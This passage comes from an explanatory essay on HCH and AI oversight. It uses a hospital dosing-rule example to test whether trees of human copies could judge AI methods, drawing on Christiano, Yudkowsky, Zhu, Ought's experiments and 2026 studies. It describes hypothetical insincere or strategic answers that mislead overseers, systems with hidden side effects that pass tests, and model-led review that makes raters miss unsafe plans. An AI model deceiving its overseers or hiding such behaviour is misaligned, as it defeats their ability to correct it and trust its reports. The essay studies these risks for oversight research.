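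If we let the doctor choose the procedure, she may be torn between options, or choose one she would regret if she understood it better. Asking what her idealized self would choose is circular until we have said how to idealize her. It also isn't enough for a procedure to produce someone who approves of it, since successful brainwashing also produces someone who approves of it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a similar worry about Christiano's modeled brain. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to feel hunger may also help people sympathize with those who suffer. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include it, and a small decision like this could greatly change the result after centuries of reflection. The essay also raises the more hopeful possibility that one answer stands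 out so clearly that almost any reflective person would eventually find it, but treats this as too uncertain to stake the future on.

The same worry applies to HCH because its output can depend on its parameters. If two trees with equally reasonable parameters produce opposite verdicts on a method, "what the doctor would endorse" has no single answer.

Some of these disagreements arise because one tree misses something. A tree too small to check how many trial patients had kidney disease might approve the dosing rule, while a larger one rejects it. Here we have good reason to prefer the larger tree, and making it even larger may not change its answer.

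Other disagreements could persist however large the trees are. Suppose the rule would prevent 100 strokes a year among 19,000 of the hospital's patients but cause 20 additional serious bleeds among the 1,000 oldest. A prudent doctor could write instructions that tell each node to begin with the total benefits and harms, or instructions that tell her to begin with the people who would do worse. If the starting point influences how she weighs the two groups, a tree with the first instructions may answer yes and a tree with the second may answer no, even when both have every number right and more nodes would not supply any missing fact.

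The hospital could run the question through a range of reasonable trees and count the method as endorsed only if every tree's answer is yes. It would still have to choose the range, but that is easier than choosing a single tree, because people can agree that five minutes per node is too short without agreeing on whether an hour or a day is best. However, some sound methods would fail because one reasonable tree's answer was no, and a wider range would make this more common.

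### Judging actions instead of futures

Christiano's main reason for thinking that a modest idealization could suffice is that the overseer has to judge only actions. In the Arbital essay *Indirect decision theory*, he describes a more demanding task, in which the utility of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

A possible world here includes its whole future, which may last billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought that a person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become radically different and wiser, and settle every open question about her values to judge such a world well. But he argued that she needs to know everything an AI system knows, and nothing more, to judge its action well enough to guide it.

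He illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI system's evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the diamond is in A. If the overseer would consider the same evidence for at least as long as the system can, she would favor A. A system that predicts her approval therefore picks A.

Now suppose she would reflect long enough to find out where the diamond is. The system is uncertain about what she would find, so it assigns a 70 percent chance to her approving of A and a 30 percent chance to her approving of B. It still picks A, so the extra reflection doesn't change the choice, although it may give her more opportunities to go wrong.

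Too little reflection by the overseer can lead the system to make a worse choice. If she would look at only half of the evidence, and that half happens to favor B, the system will expect her to approve of B and will choose it, even though the system has better evidence for A. Her reflection therefore has to take into account what the system knows, but there is little to gain from reflecting further.

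Yudkowsky had used the same boxes in his 2004 essay to explain what he meant by volition. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in A will choose A, but in a sense she wants B, because the diamond is there. An idealization built on this idea chooses the box that holds the diamond, while Christiano's requires only the best choice given the available evidence.

Rejecting many dangerous actions would take even less reflection. Christiano considers an AI system that might take its user's brain apart to learn everything about her preferences. The system could predict that she would object without modeling centuries of philosophy. In principle she might approve after careful thought, but only if she concluded that the system's confidence was justified and the situation was urgent enough for something so extreme.

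This argument also suggests that the tree for the dosing rule should be large enough to take in everything the AI system knows about the rule, since adding more levels after that should do little to improve the choice. That is a less arbitrary stopping point than a round number of years or copies, though it doesn't settle which values the doctor should apply.

The stopping point may still be far off, because a system that has learned from millions of patient records could know a great deal. More capable systems require more idealization. Christiano accepted that it was an open question whether people could use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand, and he considered it one of the key questions for the whole approach. The approach appealed to him because people could carry out this kind of reflection in the real world and train AI systems on the results, which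 nobody can do with a thousand years of solitary thought.

### Three readings of HCH

Researchers who argue about HCH often have different standards in mind. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi distinguishes three ways of reading it. He first rejects another reading, that HCH is a scientific explanation of enlightened judgment, because the world has no examples of enlightened judgment to check such an explanation against.

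HCH can instead be a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to make vague intuitions about enlightened judgment exact. Shimi borrows a test from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who suggests preferring philosophical theories that are simple and fit our intuitions where those seem reliable. One of Shimi's intuitions is that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives. HCH can do this if the doctor asks her copies to approach a question in different ways, though only from perspectives she can take up.

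Another requirement is that a judgment reached through reflection should not change without new information. HCH does worse here, since a tree of doctors who always contradict their copies reverses its answer with each added level. Shimi aims to find the most useful abstraction for aligning a question-answering system, so this kind of failure counts against HCH only if it matters for that purpose.

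On the second reading, HCH is an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than CEV but less concrete than a method for training an AI system. HCH describes a structure that builders can try to approximate, whereas CEV describes a target without indicating how to build a system that reaches it. Someone who reads HCH this way assumes that its answers are the ones we want, and asks how closely a real system could approach them and what that would require. Evidence that an approximation performs well is therefore no evidence that the doctor should accept the ideal tree's verdict.

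On the third reading, HCH is a model of computation, with the person replaced by an algorithm or by an oracle with stated properties. Hubinger's proofs about what trees of algorithms can compute belong here, as does Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved. Logical induction has guarantees of rationality, and Demski saw no reason to expect HCH to satisfy them by default. He wondered whether it would if the person could eventually notice and correct any inconsistency in the tree's beliefs that a clever bettor could exploit. It is hard to see how to prove that a real person meets this condition.

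### Whether HCH resembles one person thinking for a long time

People often explain HCH as a way to find out what someone would conclude after thinking for a very long time, though some researchers see no reason to expect it to do this. Supporters of the comparison give the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, a buyer could visit every neighborhood in every city she likes and check its safety, prices and walkability. If she had enough copies of herself, she could instead assign each check to a different copy, have others combine the results for each neighborhood, and compare the neighborhoods in pairs until one remains.

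Checking 20 features in each of 30 neighborhoods in 200 cities would take 120,000 checks. At an hour each, they would take one person 60 years of full-time work, but many copies could do them in parallel. The example assumes that the problem splits into manageable parts, each of which can be checked with little knowledge of the others.

It also leaves out what the buyer would learn by looking. After visiting fifty neighborhoods, she might discover that she cares less about restaurants and more about quiet streets, and she would look at the next fifty differently. The copies could write this down for each other, but each would start with the tastes she had at the beginning. A doctor who spent ten years following patients on the new dosing rule would develop a sense of which ones were about to get worse. A thousand copies with an hour each would have more time in total than she spent on many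 of her patients, but none of them would have her ten years of practice.

Some defenders of HCH accept that the two processes are not structurally equivalent. They use the comparison only as a source of intuition for the claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. That claim could be true even if the team reasons quite differently from any one person.

The comparison also depends on long thought being a reliable standard, but it is not clear what "a human thinking for 10,000 years" means. If HCH and the long thinker disagreed about the dosing rule, the hospital could not tell from the disagreement alone which of them to believe. The long thinker might have found a consideration that no copy had time to grasp, or she might have stopped caring about the patients.

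## Why the tree's verdict might count as the person's own

Suppose the doctor learns that the top node of the dosing tree has refused the rule. She has not read the 3,000 pages, and no single copy of her read them all, so she may fairly ask why this refusal should count as hers. The natural answer is an argument by induction. It starts with a claim about the lowest nodes, then shows that if the claim holds on one level, it also holds on the level above.

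### The argument from the bottom up

Up to now, endorsing a method has meant judging it acceptable to use. The argument also needs a sense in which the doctor can endorse an answer. Let us say she endorses an answer if she would judge it acceptable to rely on after seeing everything the node saw and checking it for as long as she liked. The argument then has three premises:

- Starting premise: every node on the lowest level gives an answer she would endorse.
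- Combining premise: a node who receives only answers she would endorse combines them into an answer she would endorse.
- Reflection premise: what she would conclude from answers she rightly trusts is what she would endorse on reflection.

In the dosing tree, the starting premise covers the 300 readers. The combining premise extends the claim to the 30 nodes above them, then to the three above those, and then to the top node. The reflection premise makes the top node's answer the doctor's considered verdict. A taller tree only requires applying the combining premise more times, so if that premise has no exceptions, the tree's height doesn't matter.

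Nobody can find out directly what the doctor would think if she understood the whole justification. But the hospital could give her one reader's ten pages and that reader's report, and ask whether the report is fair. It could do the same for a node on any other level. The argument therefore replaces the question about the whole justification with several hundred smaller ones that the hospital could ask her.

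The argument needs the tree to have a lowest level, because without one the combining premise can hold even when every answer is baseless. In the endless chain of doctors who each repeat their copy's reply, the premise holds because a doctor who repeats an answer she would endorse gives an answer she would endorse. But it still holds if every reply is a baseless "yes", since no doctor then receives an answer she would endorse.

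The starting premise doesn't require readers to settle difficult questions. The reader of page 1,204 wrote that she had found an unstated assumption about patients' kidneys and couldn't tell whether it mattered. The doctor would endorse that report because it claims no more than the reader knew. But a reader who overlooks a false step and reports that all is well violates the premise, and a few of the 300 readers will surely do this. How much their mistakes affect reports higher in the tree is a separate question.

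Christiano relies on a similar induction for AI systems that he hopes to train in rounds, with each round using help from the last. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, explains why good intentions alone are not enough for this induction to hold. Zhu expects that if well-meaning helpers delegate to one another in a chain, the hundredth will have a badly distorted idea of what the first person cared about. Christiano therefore wants each round to pass on both good intentions and extreme caution, a combination he calls corrigibility. A corrigible assistant asks its overseer when it is unsure what she would approve of.

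A node in weak HCH cannot ask the node above her anything, so she has to put her doubts in her answer. Christiano suspects that caution reinforces itself, because a cautious helper wants to learn about more ways of going wrong. He accepts that this may be false. One of the main open problems Zhu lists is how to make a system more capable without making it less aligned.

### When good parts make a bad whole

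The combining premise can fail even when every node does her job well. In one of Zhu's examples, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views, and a second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting every view three times.

The same could happen with the dosing trial. Suppose the top node asks how many safe cases the trial recorded, to judge how likely it was to reveal a rare overdose. Each of the 600 patients had four check-ups, and the node below correctly reports 2,400 check-ups without an overdose. The top node mistakes these for 2,400 patients and calculates that a flaw harming one patient in a thousand would have had only a 9 percent chance of going unnoticed (0.999^2400). Her confidence that the rule is sound rises from 50 percent to 92, enough to pass the 90 she needs to say yes. With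 the correct figure of 600 patients, it would rise only to about 65, and she would say no. If the hospital showed the doctor either node's work by itself, she would probably find nothing wrong.

Shah and colleagues expect this kind of trouble in AI systems that solve nested subproblems. A system solving one piece may lack information about the goals and constraints behind the larger task, and a system combining the pieces may misuse a result because it lacks information about how another system produced it. They compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which senior managers did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

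Better instructions could prevent much of this, for instance by telling nodes to say exactly what they are counting and why they want to know. But they would not resolve Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, which draws on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols, and his replies look like those of a fluent speaker. Searle argued that since the man understands no Chinese, following a program is not enough for understanding.

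Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) reverses the Chinese room argument. A system can have abilities that none of its parts have, so the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But then the man has no way to express his own tastes through it. If a message asks what to order for dinner, he may copy out the symbols that order fish even though he hates it.

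A good person's values normally guide what she does because she understands what she is doing. If a tree understands something that none of its nodes understands, no node can apply her values to it. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large system of this kind would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and he reports that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

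Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no obvious everyday analogy. He imagines copies who begin the day knowing arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening. If a system of such copies invented the technique, he argues, they would have to be following the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Letting them depart from the program whenever they had a moral objection would not help, because they couldn't tell whether it was using the technique for good or evil. This point about values would stand even if someone could split such a problem among short-lived copies, which is a separate question.

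### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied, in notes that appear alongside Yudkowsky's text, that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because of particular optimization pressures, where something in it searches or selects for results that nobody wanted. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them so that they become more capable without introducing such pressures, and repeat.

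Two ways of running the dosing tree show what he means. If the top node asks 10,000 copies to write the best possible case for the rule, has other copies pick the most convincing one, and reads only that, she selects for persuasiveness. A case that hides a flaw well may then beat an honest one. She selects much less for persuasiveness if she instead gives each copy ten pages and asks what is wrong with them. So the reply answers the suspicion that a group of decent people will develop bad aims simply because the group is large. But Christiano agreed that decent agents can together carry out a harmful search, in which case "we're back to square one".

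A commenter objected that the pressure obviously exists, since even ordinary people who act for others often serve themselves instead. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and hadn't claimed to have done so. He added that a human agent comes with an evolutionary history of such pressure. Copies of one doctor at least care about the same patients, while employees of a firm may not. But Christiano also named sources of pressure that could arise inside the tree, including patterns that spread from person to person because they are good at spreading.

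He thought that much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can break up cognitive work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. These could show how much a tree can do without a dangerous search. I don't think they could show that its conclusions belong to the doctor, because a system may have no hostile aims and still leave her values out, just as the man in the Chinese room doesn't choose his dinner even though nobody there is plotting against him.

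Another commenter suggested that the nodes' good character only rules out sabotage, and that the tree as a whole is aligned because of a careful plan, made in advance, for how each node should act. A lookup table could in principle carry out such a plan. On this reading, the verdict is the doctor's because she would endorse the plan, but her endorsement makes the verdict hers only if she understands what the plan would lead to.

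Companies are a more encouraging comparison. A commenter named Eli observed that they produce things no employee could produce alone, yet seem only moderately misaligned. He suggested that this is because their executives know roughly what the whole company is doing and why.

Yudkowsky asked for a narrower assumption to replace the false one that good parts make a good whole. One candidate is that a node may rely on work she cannot follow if she understands the claim it supports and has good reason to trust the checking. Suppose the dosing justification uses unfamiliar mathematics to prove that no patient with healthy kidneys will receive more than 10 milligrams a day. A thousand copies could each check that a single line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, without any of them understanding the proof. The top node wouldn't understand it either, but she knows what 10 milligrams does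 to a patient, so she can judge whether the limit is acceptable.

Now suppose the proof shows only that the rule achieves the lowest possible "burden score", and the score weighs strokes against bleeds in a way no copy can put into words. The checking may be just as reliable, but the top node doesn't know what she would be approving. Yudkowsky's objection then applies in full.

### Approving each step and rejecting the conclusion

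The reflection premise can fail even if every node understands her work. Zhu considers an AI assistant that thinks only in ways its operator approves of and still, by accident, persuades the operator to become a suicide bomber. This could happen because several next steps may be acceptable at any point, and the choice among them can lead almost anywhere. Zhu thinks the problem may be severe but doesn't treat it as fatal, because a brilliant human assistant could have the same effect and more rational people should be harder to lead astray. Zhu says users should expect such an assistant to reason in ways they approve of, but not to reach the conclusions they would have reached.

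That isn't enough to make the verdict the doctor's own. Suppose the copies agree that a death from a bleed is as bad as a death from a stroke, that the hospital should prevent as many deaths as it can, and that treating the frailest patients takes time from everyone else. They conclude that the hospital should stop treating the frailest patients. The doctor might accept each statement by itself, then see the conclusion and decide that one of them must be wrong. That would be good reasoning, because a terrible conclusion is evidence against the steps that led to it.

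The top node can reason in the same way if she receives the conclusion in plain terms. If she reads only that the rule "passed ethical review", she has nothing to object to. Reports therefore need to describe what a conclusion would mean for actual patients, even when the argument behind it seems sound.

### Whether the answer is sincere

The reflection premise applies to answers that the doctor rightly trusts. She can rightly trust a reply if the copy who wrote it was trying to tell her what that copy had found. But a copy may have other aims, like the one who writes a cancer treatment instead of a verdict.

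A perfect HCH outputs what the person would write, even when that doesn't answer the question. In an extreme example from discussions of HCH, the person at the top of the tree is asked for the capital of France, but she knows that writing "42" will save the world and that writing anything else will doom it. Any decent person in her place would write "42", so a perfect HCH outputs "42" too.

Choosing a doctor who never misleads her colleagues may not prevent this. HCH preserves her values, but her goals can still change, because goals depend on what a person is able to do. If someone gave her a trillion dollars, she would soon be doing things she had never considered, while still caring about the same things. A node who can call on a million copies also has new options. She may see a danger that she has no time to explain to the hospital, and decide that a misleading answer would protect patients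 better than an honest one.

Suppose the top node concludes that the dosing rule is sound and that the hospital should adopt it. She also expects that if she says yes, the managers will trust the same AI system with a much riskier decision next month. So she says no, even though she endorses the rule. The harm she fears would come from her saying yes, not from adopting the rule alone. In one sense the refusal is entirely her own, because she would choose to write it. But the hospital wanted to know what she thinks of the rule, and her refusal misleads it about that.

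Copies have less reason to mislead each other because they want the same things for the patients. A full report from one normally helps the next do what both want. The exception is when a copy expects the node above to misjudge the facts. She might leave out a rare side effect because she fears the top node will overreact to it, and the top node would then be wrong to trust her report. Insincere answers seem more likely at the top of the tree, where the answer goes to a hospital whose managers may want something different.

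A defender of HCH can reply that the first such system doesn't have to decide which questions are worth asking. Its purpose is to help researchers design better systems. A hierarchy that works on whatever questions they give it, even badly chosen ones, would be good enough for that, and a later system could do more.

The original argument for trusting HCH was that it does what the person would do. But the meek version has to do something else whenever the person would set the question aside, so the argument doesn't apply in those cases. A strict answer format doesn't help either, because a node who may write only the name of a city will look for one that conveys "42".

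It would probably help more to choose someone who values giving an honest opinion for its own sake, as a good expert witness does, and to tell her that the hospital wants only her opinion of the rule. She would still write "42" to save the world, but few consequences of a dosing verdict would tempt her that strongly. She would have much more reason to answer strategically if the question were whether to release a powerful new AI system.

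### What the tree has to know

A sincere verdict can still be wrong if nobody in the tree knew enough. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that an overseer could rule out misalignment if she knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs, a condition they call informed oversight. In Christiano's example of the two boxes, the overseer similarly has to consider the evidence the system has.

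They use "knew" in a very broad sense. It includes habits that the system learned in training but cannot describe, much as people cannot report their unconscious biases. A factor would count even if researchers could detect it only with a probe, a small model trained to read the system's internal activity.

So some nodes in the dosing tree would need tools for examining the AI system itself, in addition to the 3,000 pages. Suppose the system has learned to give lower doses to patients who arrive at night, because more of the night patients in its training data had injuries that bled easily. If the system cannot put this into words, it won't be in the justification, and 334 careful nodes could read every page without finding out.

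Yudkowsky describes the related problem that it is easy to check that something does a job but hard to check that it does nothing else. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes while also using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. The program would pass any test of whether it solves the cube. Similarly, a dosing rule could give good doses while also ordering unnecessary blood tests from a company that profits from them.

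Christiano's remedy is an overseer who is smarter than the system and can see into its thinking, for instance because the system shares part of its network with another system that generates explanations. A large tree might be smart enough for this, but it would still need the explanations, and Zhu called producing them for arbitrary thinking a major open problem. Without them, the top node can only follow one of the two simple policies, approving based on results or refusing whatever she cannot follow, and adding more copies who cannot follow it either does not make the choice easier. Christiano described the same choice in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, using the example of a particle accelerator whose design rests on an AI system's inscrutable argument about physics.

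Even with all this knowledge, the doctor might not endorse outputs "correctly", because HCH defines only what she would endorse. The reason to expect her to judge well has to come from the induction.

Even an overseer who met the whole condition could approve something harmful. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs a new compound without knowing it has destructive properties. Likewise, a drug given under the dosing rule might interact badly with a medicine that nobody has invented yet.

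In other cases the doctor knows more than the system. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on important information by talking, so a system that has only the digital records can make poor decisions. The doctor may remember that nurses on one ward routinely hold back a dose before surgery, so the trial there did not test the rule as written. Every copy starts with this memory and can take it into account when reading the results from that ward.

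### A refusal and an approval

The dosing tree's refusal holds up well against these objections. The tree refused because evidence about patients with kidney disease is lacking. The doctor can understand that reason, and the hospital could show her the relevant pages and trial records in half an hour. If she agrees that they justify refusing, she no longer has to rely on the induction or wonder whether the top node was sincere.

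Now suppose the AI system changes the rule to exclude patients with kidney disease, and the top node says yes. Nobody can confirm this in half an hour. The doctor has to trust that the readers missed nothing serious, that the nodes above them understood what they were combining, that the top node meant what she wrote, and that the tree received all the important information the AI system had. If the doctor thinks each of these is 97 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance all four are true is about 89 percent. If one is false, the rule might still be sound, but the tree's approval would give her much less reason to think so.

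## Whether many short judgments add up to a sound view of a method

A yes from the dosing tree is useful only if people who each work for an hour can together judge the rule properly. Factored cognition is the idea of breaking intellectual work into small pieces that separate people can do. For HCH, the factored cognition hypothesis is that the top node correctly answers every question in some set Q.

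How plausible the hypothesis is depends on Q. If Q includes every question anyone could ask, the hypothesis is false, since no amount of thinking will reveal what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. But a test of approval only needs Q to contain the questions q(m) about whether to allow a method. The right answer to q(m) is what the doctor would say if she could take in and weigh everything available to the tree.

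A weaker hypothesis is that every question in Q can be split into steps, each of which a person could check in an hour. Even if this is true, HCH could fail, because the nodes have to find the right split themselves. In debate, the competing AI systems find the split, and the judge may only have to check the one step they dispute. The 3,000-page justification helps the nodes somewhat, because it is already divided into sections. But the AI system arranged those sections to lead to its conclusion, and the nodes may need a different division to find a flaw.

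### Questions that split and questions that don't

The question "Is this calculation right?" can be divided among nodes without losing anything, though individual nodes will sometimes make mistakes. If the rule produced doses for 600 patients, 300 nodes can each recalculate two of them, and the nodes above need only collect the results. None of the 300 needs to know anything about the other patients.

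The question "Is this pattern of evidence convincing?" is harder. Suppose 12 of the 600 patients bruised easily a few days after starting a common antibiotic. Twelve nodes each see one of these patients and reasonably think that a bruise is nothing unusual in someone taking a blood thinner, so none of them mentions it in a one-page report. A doctor who spent a month reading all 600 records might well have noticed the pattern. Once somebody suspects the antibiotic, the tree can easily count bruises among patients who took it and patients who didn't, but it is much worse at forming a suspicion that depends on seeing many cases side by side.

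With enough nodes, the tree could test every suspicion on a list. If the hospital stocks 1,500 drugs, a large tree could test all of the roughly 1.1 million pairs that might interact badly with the rule. But if each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, the tree will get about 1,100 false alarms. Data from 600 patients is too little to tell these from real problems, so somebody still needs the judgment to see which alarms are worth pursuing.

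However the nodes divide the question "Is this risk acceptable?", a judgment remains. They can estimate separately how many strokes the rule prevents and how many bleeds it causes, but then a node has to compare the two. The doctor at that node could ask a copy of herself whether one stroke is worse than three bleeds and scale up from the answer. But that assumes harms add up, and she may think twenty bleeds among the frailest patients are worse than twenty spread across the hospital.

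### Skill that takes years to learn

Every copy begins with the senior doctor's clinical experience, a real advantage over a group of newcomers, but the copies cannot gain a skill she lacks. For example, the justification might depend on a statistician's feel for when a model fits its data suspiciously well. A copy can read a chapter about this and summarize it, but the summary conveys only the rules, not the feel for applying them.

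Learning a subject also changes the questions people ask. A medical student who wants to know why a patient is breathless may work through a list of fifty causes, while an experienced doctor asks two questions and has a good idea of the cause. In a subject the doctor doesn't know, copies of the doctor will split questions the way the student does. Adding more copies at the bottom of the tree won't help much if the copies near the top ask the wrong questions.

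The hospital could replace the single doctor with a small team, since the definition doesn't require each node to be one person. A doctor, a statistician and a pharmacologist together would cover more of what the rule requires. But the verdict would then be the team's, and the doctor would have to trust colleagues whose work she can't fully check. A team also wouldn't supply a skill that no human has, and a method that no human understands may well depend on such a skill.

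### Checking an insight and having one

Alex Zhu raised this difficulty in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Epistemically dominating an AI system roughly means knowing everything useful that it knows, so that its opinion gives no further reason to change one's mind. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often in flashes of insight he couldn't explain. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them correct.

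Zhu retells a story about Ramanujan solving a puzzle. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator, that solved the whole class of such puzzles. When asked how he did it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

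A tree could solve the original puzzle without any insight. There are only 451 possible street lengths, so 451 nodes could each try one, and one would find that a street of 288 houses works. The house is number 204, because the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. But the nodes would have no reason to think of the continued fraction.

Zhu accepted that people can verify Ramanujan's results by putting the reasoning into explicit steps. He doubted that such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results because, as far as he knew, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. This objection matters more if we want HCH to make discoveries than if we want it to judge methods, because when an AI system supplies a theorem with a proof, the nodes can check the proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

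A dosing rule has no proof of that kind. If the AI system gives a patient 4 milligrams by generalizing from a million earlier cases, the nodes have to work out how it chooses doses. A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem prover and then reproduce its reasoning. The commenter saw no reason to expect this to be quick, because understanding a program can take far more work than running it and may require new theory.

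Another commenter suggested a less ambitious version, in which HCH rejects any computation it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the original effort. This limits the danger, but it also rules out sound methods that work by insight alone, as would any policy of rejecting what nobody can follow.

### The comparison with bureaucracies

Some critics of HCH point out that large organizations full of capable, well-meaning people often do badly at problems that a few of those people could solve together in a room. Since HCH's nodes are copies of a human, these critics expect the tree to have much the same trouble. They agree that some work splits very well, such as assembling cars or making interchangeable parts for a competitive market. But solving a whole problem this way requires every essential part of it to split, and a single exception can spoil the result.

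Defenders point out that much of what goes wrong in companies comes from conflicting interests, which is how economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms. Departments protect their budgets, and employees claim credit for each other's work. Copies of one doctor have little reason to do either.

The critics reply that even startups of about twenty people, whose members mostly want the same thing, struggle to coordinate, often because people don't know how much something matters to someone else. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one group of housemates trusted each other to be honest about their contacts but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiation stopped. A node in the dosing tree has the same difficulty,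 since the reader of page 1,204 cannot tell how much an assumption about kidneys matters to the top node, even if the two agree about what is good for patients.

A better reply is that HCH doesn't have to pay for labor. A company has to limit how many managers it hires, but an HCH tree can use ten copies of the person to check that each report contains what the node above needed to know. The person also has to work out a good procedure only once, because every node is the same person and can follow the same instructions. In strong HCH, the nodes could also organize themselves into small teams, hold discussions, or offer prizes for solving a problem.

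But designing the better organization is itself a hard problem. Most people probably believe that an organization made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual faults, including many people in organizations that have those faults. Real organizations can also give one person far more time than HCH, where each node gets at most an hour. A hospital can have one pharmacologist work on the dosing rule for a year, and by the end she may understand all of it.

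Ought proposes a way to catch failures that go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. A node could turn the entire tree of questions and answers into a data structure for further copies to examine. But these copies also see only a small part at a time. If they can't solve a complex problem by combining local thinking, they may not be able to diagnose a complex tree that way either.

For a test of approval, the most useful reply is that the tree can admit it doesn't know. A company that can't agree on a product still has to sell something, but the top node can write "I can't tell", in which case the hospital keeps its old doses. A tree with all the faults of a bureaucracy could therefore be a safe judge, provided its nodes notice when they can't judge a question.

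### What Ought's experiments found

Experiments with people give some idea of how often they notice. Ought (2018) was using two web apps to study how people split up tasks. In Mosaic they ask and answer subquestions, as in HCH, while in Relay they can devise their own strategies. In a relay, each person works on a problem and then leaves it, with notes, to the next. In a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, which is about such games, someone who had watched the participants wrote that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question, and that he had learned more about the software and strategies such work requires.

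Ought (2020) ran a more informative test. An expert read a whole movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations as evidence against each step.

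Other participants, who had not read the review, saw one step without the others and estimated the probability that its conclusion was true, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. Ought analyzed arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones. In their longest form, the arguments had about four steps each. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance, so the participants had no useful prior knowledge.

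The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the different judgments of a step and how high the combined figure had to be for a claim to pass. At the most favorable setting, which Ought chose after seeing the data, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and only 1 of the 25 false ones did. At a less strict setting, 12 true claims and 9 false ones passed.

In 8 of those 9 cases, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the reviewer emphasized the movie's politics and was excited that the movie was spreading. These seemed like enough evidence, but the reviewer was excited because of the movie's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and the review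 had no sentence about what the reviewer was not glad about.

Of the 12 true claims that failed at this setting, 6 rested on indirect or ambiguous evidence. For example, a critic may show that a film is good by describing several scenes at length, and no short quotation from the description conveys this. The bruises in the dosing trial pose the same difficulty, but here it arises within a single page. Ought expected larger trees to help, but could not say whether two-level arguments did significantly better than one-level arguments.

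These judges were strangers who disagreed widely about the same steps and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so copies of a careful doctor should do better. But both experts had read the whole review, so the judges received a breakdown from people who already knew the answer. In HCH nobody has read everything, and the nodes must produce the breakdown themselves.

### When a language model does the splitting

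AI systems can now split questions into subtasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. A human rater could edit those answers and completed the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

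The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5 percent of the time without help and 64.5 percent of the time with the subtasks. With the subtasks, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2 percent to 21.8 percent on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. The raters were making more of the same mistakes as the model they were supposed to be checking.

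The effect on dangerous plans matters most for an overseer. Raters with subtasks did better on safe plans, but they judged 84.9 percent of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 89.7 percent for unassisted raters. The hospital should expect this kind of error if it lets the AI system that wrote the dosing rule also divide up the review.

The subtasks did help a lot in some areas, raising accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing what caused the differences. On one set of factual questions, the model filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people accept a plausible answer than of whether problems can be broken into parts. In HCH, copies of the doctor would answer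 the subquestions. But a hospital can't hire those copies, and in any system it could build, AI would supply most of the answers.

### Subquestions that experts dispute

Splitting a question also doesn't guarantee that the pieces are easy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those where human judgment is systematically flawed.

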